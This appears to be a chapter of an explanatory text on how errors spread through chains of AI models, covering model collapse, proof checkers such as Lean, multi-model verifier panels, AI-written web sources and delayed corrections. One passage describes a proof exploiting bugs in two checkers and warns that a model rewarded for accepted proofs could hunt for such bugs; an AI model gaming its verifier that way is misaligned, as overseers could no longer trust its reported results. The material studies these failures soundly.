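The web contains text from many models, so a developer may train a model partly on the output of a competitor's. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network, with an arrow from each source of data to each model that trains on it. For several standard kinds of statistical model, they work out which models in the network eventually collapse. They define collapse as a model's error growing without limit relative to the error it would have if trained on the same amount of real data.

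A stable source, such as real data or a model that has stopped training, is one that never changes. If a group of models trains repeatedly without receiving data from a stable source, either directly or indirectly, every model in the group collapses, and so does every model that the group's text reaches.

Suppose models C, D and E train only on one another's output, while model B trains on both human text and E's output. C, D and E collapse because they receive no outside data. B also collapses, even if 99% of its data is human-written, because the errors it receives from E keep growing.

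That could take a very long time. If E supplies 1% of B's data, an error in E passes to B at roughly a hundredth of its size, so it adds roughly one ten-thousandth as much squared error. The theorem describes what happens after unlimited rounds, and B's developer might well notice the problem in E long before then.

Adding one link can also destabilise a whole network of models. Suppose several models train on text from model A, which is fixed, and one of them, model B, trains on nothing else. If A's developer then starts training A only on B's text, A and B form a loop that no outside data reach. Every model that trains on text from A or B eventually collapses, including one that also trains on human text.

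A model that learns only from an unchanging teacher does not collapse by this definition, but it can still learn the teacher's mistakes. The theory also assumes that the truth stays fixed. If it changed, the teacher would become out of date, as the models with inherited weights did in Le's experiment.

The point where outside data enter can therefore matter as much as the amount. In the example with five sources, giving human text to C alone would prevent collapse in all four models, because C's output reaches D and E, and E's output reaches B. The theory requires only that human text make up at least some fixed share of C's training data in every round.

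## External checks: what counts as one, where to put it and how it fails

A check is external if its verdict would change when the facts changed, even if the models and everything they had written stayed the same. For example, a program that compares a cost figure with the company's filing is an external check, because a different filing would lead to a different verdict. A model that only rereads the finished report is not an external check, since it would see the same text and reach the same verdict whatever the company had spent.

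### Applying the test

| Check | What its verdict depends on | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Whether each step follows the rules of logic | A theorem that differs from the one people meant |
| Program run | What the program does | Behaviour that no test covers |
| Retrieved page | The facts, if the writer had a way of knowing them | Later changes, and anything the writer made up |
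| Second model without tools | The text and the model's weights | Mistakes that both models make |
| Human reader | What the reader knows or looks up | Everything else |

Mathematical facts cannot change, so for a proof checker it is easier to imagine changing the proof. If one valid step is replaced with a wrong one that the model rates just as highly, the model's rating of the proof stays the same, but the checker now rejects it.

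A second model without tools fails the test but can still correct mistakes, because its weights may contain facts that the first model lacks. In *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring* (Sakib and Das, 2026), two small models from 2024, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, answered multiple-choice questions and then revised their answers after reading each other's reasoning. On 58 cybersecurity questions, Phi-3 corrected 20 answers and changed one from right to wrong, which raised its accuracy from 60% to 93%. Gemma-2 rose from 88% to 93%. On 98 networking questions, Gemma-2 ended with one fewer right answer than it started with. The exchange helped most where one model knew much more than the other. But if a security standard had changed since their training, both models could have agreed on the old one.

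A human reader counts as an external check only if they know the facts, as Illingworth did with the invented 27%, or look them up. Bhavneet Singh (2025), in *Epistemic Destabilization*, argues that overloaded reviewers stop tracing claims to evidence and rely instead on format, fluency and the number of citations. The paper has no new data, so this is a hypothesis, but a reviewer who works that way is judging only features of the text that the models themselves produced.

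### A proof of 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with AI. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero. Those points determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof has 17 million lines, far too many for anyone to read. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct.

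Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the *kernel* does this checking. Proofs can use results from Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems that the kernel has already checked.

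A short calculation shows why the length did no harm. Suppose a model proposes the steps of a proof one by one, and each proposal is wrong with probability *e*. A checker accepts every right step, but also accepts a wrong one with probability *m*. If the model tries again after each rejection, the chance that an accepted step is wrong is

*em* / (1 − *e* + *em*).

With *e* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.01, this is about 0.0011. A proof of 1,000 steps would then be free of errors 33% of the time, and a proof of 10,000 steps almost never. If *m* is zero, the chance of a wrong step is also zero, so a longer proof takes more work but is no less reliable. The model then needs only one valid attempt at each step, whereas it had to be right most of the time when agents voted on moves in the Towers of Hanoi.

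Software has bugs, so *m* is never guaranteed to be zero. The two communities therefore used several checkers, some written by outside contributors and in different programming languages. Two of these come with a formal proof, assuming set theory, that they cannot accept a false theorem. According to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), all 175,187 modules of the proof compiled, and its main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independently written kernel called nanoda accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes.

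Using more than one checker was a sensible precaution. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about what happens when you repeatedly halve a number if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof because of a bug. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes the developers as saying that they released a fix one hour after receiving a bug report.

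Nanoda did not have this bug, but Lean's reference manual (2026) notes that a single proof could exploit both the kernel bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda, as Kumar demonstrated. Two checkers with different bugs protect well against accidental mistakes, which would rarely hit both, but less well against a system that searches for any proof the checkers will accept. A model rewarded for accepted proofs could become such a system.

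The check also has to run. Hales reports that Anthropic's AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September 2026, reached 13 million lines in 11 days. By comparison, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture has 500,000 lines and took people about 20 working years. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician who blogs about Lean describes trying to compile the Fermat proof and quickly running out of memory. Compiling it took a machine with 96 processor cores. Dozens of people reported that the code for the Riemann proof had compiled.

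### What a proof checker cannot settle

A proof checker establishes that a formal statement follows from the axioms. It cannot establish that the statement says what people meant. Xena illustrates this with a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3,

*aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*.

In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed. This mistake would be discovered, because no proof of a false statement should pass. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof then passes and the theorem's name looks right. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement, call it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove something else.

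Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published a formal statement of the real Riemann hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* sixteen months before the proof appeared, and specialists in Lean and number theory had vetted the version in Mathlib. Those communities copied that statement into a separate file, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Checks of this kind still need human judgement, according to the Lean manual, but people only had to judge a definition and not the 17 million lines of code.

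Other results have weaker links between the code and the claim. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with code and estimates that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, but a reader who hears that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it does.

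Sometimes the statement is too long to check comfortably. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, presents a 43.1-million-line proof of a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions needed to state the theorem take up about 5,600 lines, and the mathematician who writes Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. By that account, the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. This is reasonable evidence, but weaker than a careful reading of the definitions. The project also found a problem in a published human argument and had to work around it, so the checker exposed a mistake that the models could otherwise have repeated.

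### When models judge the proofs

Much current mathematics is not yet in a form that Lean can use, and researchers who set AI to work on it often rely on other models as critics. In *VIVA LA VIDA*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) recorded every step of such a system as it worked on an open problem about error-correcting codes. In this problem, Alice tries to get a message to Bob by exchanging bits with him while an adversary erases some of them. The goal is to find the largest share of erased bits that a code can tolerate. Earlier work had placed the answer between 3/5 and 2/3.

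The researchers ran the system three times, with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.7 writing the proofs. When the writing model claimed that an attempt was complete, a panel of three verifiers, one from each model, reviewed it, and all three had to approve. In 186 hours, the panel reviewed twelve attempts and approved none.

In ten of the twelve cases, the Claude verifier had not given a judgement. Eight times the software could not read its output, and twice the verifier returned a technical error. The system recorded each of these failures as a rejection. Because approval had to be unanimous, even a flawless proof would have failed in all ten cases. Nothing in the results revealed the fault, so the panel appeared to be strict. Xu and colleagues suggest recording a missing review separately from a rejection. Another safeguard would be to occasionally submit a proof known to be correct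 and check whether the panel approves it.

The Gemini verifier approved three attempted proofs that the answer was exactly 2/3, but the GPT verifier rejected them all. A system with only the Gemini verifier would have announced a solution each time. Xu and colleagues conclude that having different models as critics was essential, but they did not test whether a second review by the same model would also have caught the problem, and no expert examined the three proofs.

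After each attempt, another model extracted *lemmas*, small results with their proofs, from both the attempt and its reviews. It stored them in a library that later provers could search. Of the 93 new lemmas, 24 came from reviews. In one review, the verifier pointed out that setting *p* equal to 1/2 − *p*/8 gives *p* = 4/9, not 5/8. The arithmetic is right, but the equation belonged to an argument that the verifier was rejecting. The result was stored without that context, so a later prover would have taken it for an established fact about the codes.

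Later provers did come across these lemmas. Of 1,469 answers from the library, 174 (12%) cited at least one lemma from a review. Nearly all of those answers went to the run in which GPT-5.4 wrote the proofs. None of that run's attempts reached the verifiers, so the lemmas it received must have come from reviews in the other runs.

It is unknown whether those lemmas misled anyone, because Xu and colleagues did not repeat the work without them. The other 69 lemmas were no safer in principle, since nobody had verified the attempts they came from either. Labeling a lemma "from a rejected argument" would preserve the missing context, but a prover would still not know whether the lemma was true.

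### Sources that models wrote

That library looked like an outside source to a prover, although models had written everything in it. This is *false grounding*, in which a chain retrieves text as evidence but the text comes from models that had no access to the facts in question. Web search can cause the same problem on a much larger scale.

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions from real people about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Detection software classified about 16% of the distinct pages cited in the answers as AI-generated. All four services cited such pages, and the share was highest for questions about the environment. The detector can make mistakes and a model-written page can be accurate, so 16% is not an error rate. But a user who sees a citation will often assume that a person wrote the cited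 page.

Ordinary search results also contain model-written text. Google placed an AI-written overview above the usual links for 51.5% of representative real queries, according to *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026). The overviews drew on quite different pages from the usual results. The usual results were more likely to come from popular websites or from government and educational institutions. An agent that reads only the top of the results page may therefore read another model's summary of weaker sources.

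Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, tested how AI-written articles affect answers based on search results. They took 1,000 questions with known answers and collected ten web pages for each. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote 20 new articles per question by combining some of those pages. The researchers added these one at a time until two thirds of the available pages were AI-written. By then, AI-written articles filled about 80% of the top ten search results. GPT-5-nano answered the questions using the search results, and its accuracy stayed between 68% and 71%.

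The articles did no harm because they contained the right answer more often than the original pages did (67% of the time, compared with 52%). Each article combined several sources, which probably explains the difference. The articles were also written directly from those sources, whereas a real web page may be a rewrite of a rewrite.

Suppose eight of the top ten search results are rewrites of the same news report. The newspaper then corrects a figure in the report, but the rewrites keep the old one. A model that compares the ten pages will find the old figure in eight of them and may reject the correction as an outlier. Counting pages with a common origin as one source would prevent this, but a search system would have to identify where each page's information came from.

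Yu, Kim and Kim also tested articles that GPT-5-nano wrote without sources and then altered to contain false names and numbers. With BM25, a standard method that ranks pages by matching words, these articles made up 19% of the top results at the end, and accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.6%. When GPT-5-nano ranked the pages instead, almost none of the false articles reached the top ten. This protection probably works best on familiar topics, as with the repairs that later agents made in pipelines.

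### Corrections that arrive late

An accurate external check can still come too late. Other agents may have built on the false claim by then, which is one reason to check at each handoff. In theory, if an agent has already changed its answer, a correction calculated for the old answer can also push the new one too far.

Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analyses this with a model from control theory. In its simplest form, an agent's estimate has an error *e*(*t*) in round *t*, and each correction is proportional to the error *δ* rounds earlier:

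*e*(*t* + 1) = *e*(*t*) − *β* *e*(*t* − *δ*).

Here *β* is the strength of the correction. Suppose an agent's cost estimate has been $10 billion too high for several rounds when the corrections begin. The table gives the remaining error in billions of dollars.

| Round | No delay, *β* = 0.8 | Two rounds' delay, *β* = 0.3 | Two rounds' delay, *β* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
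| 2 | 0.4 | 4 | −6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 | −14 |
| 4 | 0.0 | −1.1 | −15.6 |
| 6 | 0.0 | −2.6 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 0.0 | −1.6 | 21.5 |

The strong correction removes nearly all the error in two rounds if there is no delay. When it arrives two rounds late, it makes the estimate swing back and forth more and more widely, because the agent keeps receiving corrections for an error it has already removed. The gentler correction overshoots a little and then settles.

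To find where the swings begin to grow, try solutions of the form *e*(*t*) = *zᵗ*. For a delay of two rounds this gives

*z*³ − *z*² + *β* = 0.

The error dies out if all three roots have a size below 1. At the limit, two of them are a pair of complex numbers of size exactly 1, and the third must be −*β*, because the product of all three is −*β*. The roots also have to add up to 1, and their pairwise products to 0. Together these conditions require *β*² + *β* = 1, so the limit is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. For a delay of *δ* rounds, it is

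2 sin(*π* / (4*δ* + 2)),

which is 2 without a delay, 1 for one round and 0.28 for five. In Itkin's full model, agents also move towards their neighbours' estimates, and some agents always know the truth. If their messages arrive at once, the limit can be somewhat higher.

The experiments give this theory only limited support. In one, six open models estimated quantities. A program with access to the right answers calculated each delayed correction from the equation, and the agents were prompted to follow it. With *β* = 0.5 and a delay of five rounds, five of the models overshot the truth in both directions in at least 96% of runs, and the sixth did so in 58%. Without a delay, this happened in at most 4% of runs. So the models can carry out delayed instructions, but the program imposed the equation on them, and an ordinary verifier may not behave that way.

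Itkin's larger experiment used 400 factual questions and the model Qwen3.8. Three agents discussed each question with four others that always gave wrong answers, while a verifier with reference material responded either immediately or five rounds late. On one set of questions, 11.8% of the later answers were wrong with immediate verification and 11.1% with delayed verification. On the other set, 7.8% were wrong in both conditions. Agents often declined to answer, and Itkin could not determine whether the delay made the group's errors more or less variable. In the September revision of the paper, which first appeared in June 2026, Itkin reports these results too cautiously to support a claim that delay destabilises agents.

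A likely reason for the difference is that some corrections go out of date and others don't. "Lower your estimate by five billion" is wrong once the agent has lowered it, but "The author was Darwin, not Wallace" is still correct however late it arrives. If that is the reason, a verifier that may be slow should give the correct value rather than the size of the change.

Itkin also calculated, without using any language models, which agents should receive a limited number of checks. The example has 15 agents in three close groups of five, with a single link between neighbouring groups and enough resources to correct eight agents. A measure of how much random error builds up fell from 9.1 to 2.9 when the checks went to the agents with the most connections, to 2.5 when they went to agents chosen at random, and to 2.3 when each check was added where it lowered the measure most. The best-connected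 agents sit next to one another at the links between groups, so checks placed there probably overlap.

### A few human examples in self-play

Outside information can also steer a chain without checking its individual outputs. In R-Zero, where a model writes its own problems and trains on answers chosen by vote, those answers became less accurate from round to round. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) added a small number of human examples to this procedure and called it R-Few. The examples came from WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web.

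The Challenger gets up to five randomly chosen human examples before writing each problem. The Solver then trains on a mixture of human examples and synthetic problems, using only those it solves between 30% and 70% of the time. The synthetic problems still get their labels from a majority vote.

The table gives average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning. General-Reasoner is a model trained on the whole of WebInstruct.

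| Training | Human examples | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of WebInstruct | about 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of WebInstruct | about 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With 5% of the collection, R-Few beat R-Zero by 2.5 points on the smaller model and 3.0 on the larger one. Some of that gain had nothing to do with human examples, because R-Few also gives the Challenger a warm-up stage and selects the Solver's problems differently. Without the new selection method, the larger model's average in mathematics fell from 71.0 to 69.1. Yu, Liang and colleagues did not report a run with all of these changes and no human examples. The comparison between 1% and 5% is better evidence for the effect of human examples, because only the amount of human data changed.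 The increase added 0.8 points on the smaller model and 1.6 on the larger one.

The human examples seem to have kept the problems from drifting. In R-Zero, a measure of the variety of the problems' wording fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It later rose, but only as the problems became extremely long. In R-Few, both variety and length stayed steady.

A method called SPICE uses outside text more directly. It takes both the problems and their answers from documents, so the Solver has to match something outside the models. SPICE scored 51.4 with the smaller model and 55.4 with the larger one, slightly better than R-Few in one case and slightly worse in the other. These scores come from a different research group's experiments, so small differences are hard to interpret.

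Human examples helped most in the subject they came from, although mathematics examples also helped in other subjects, so a developer would probably need examples from every subject that matters. It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts, because the Solver trained for only 100 steps. The model that eventually answered 1 to every problem had kept improving for at least 400 steps.
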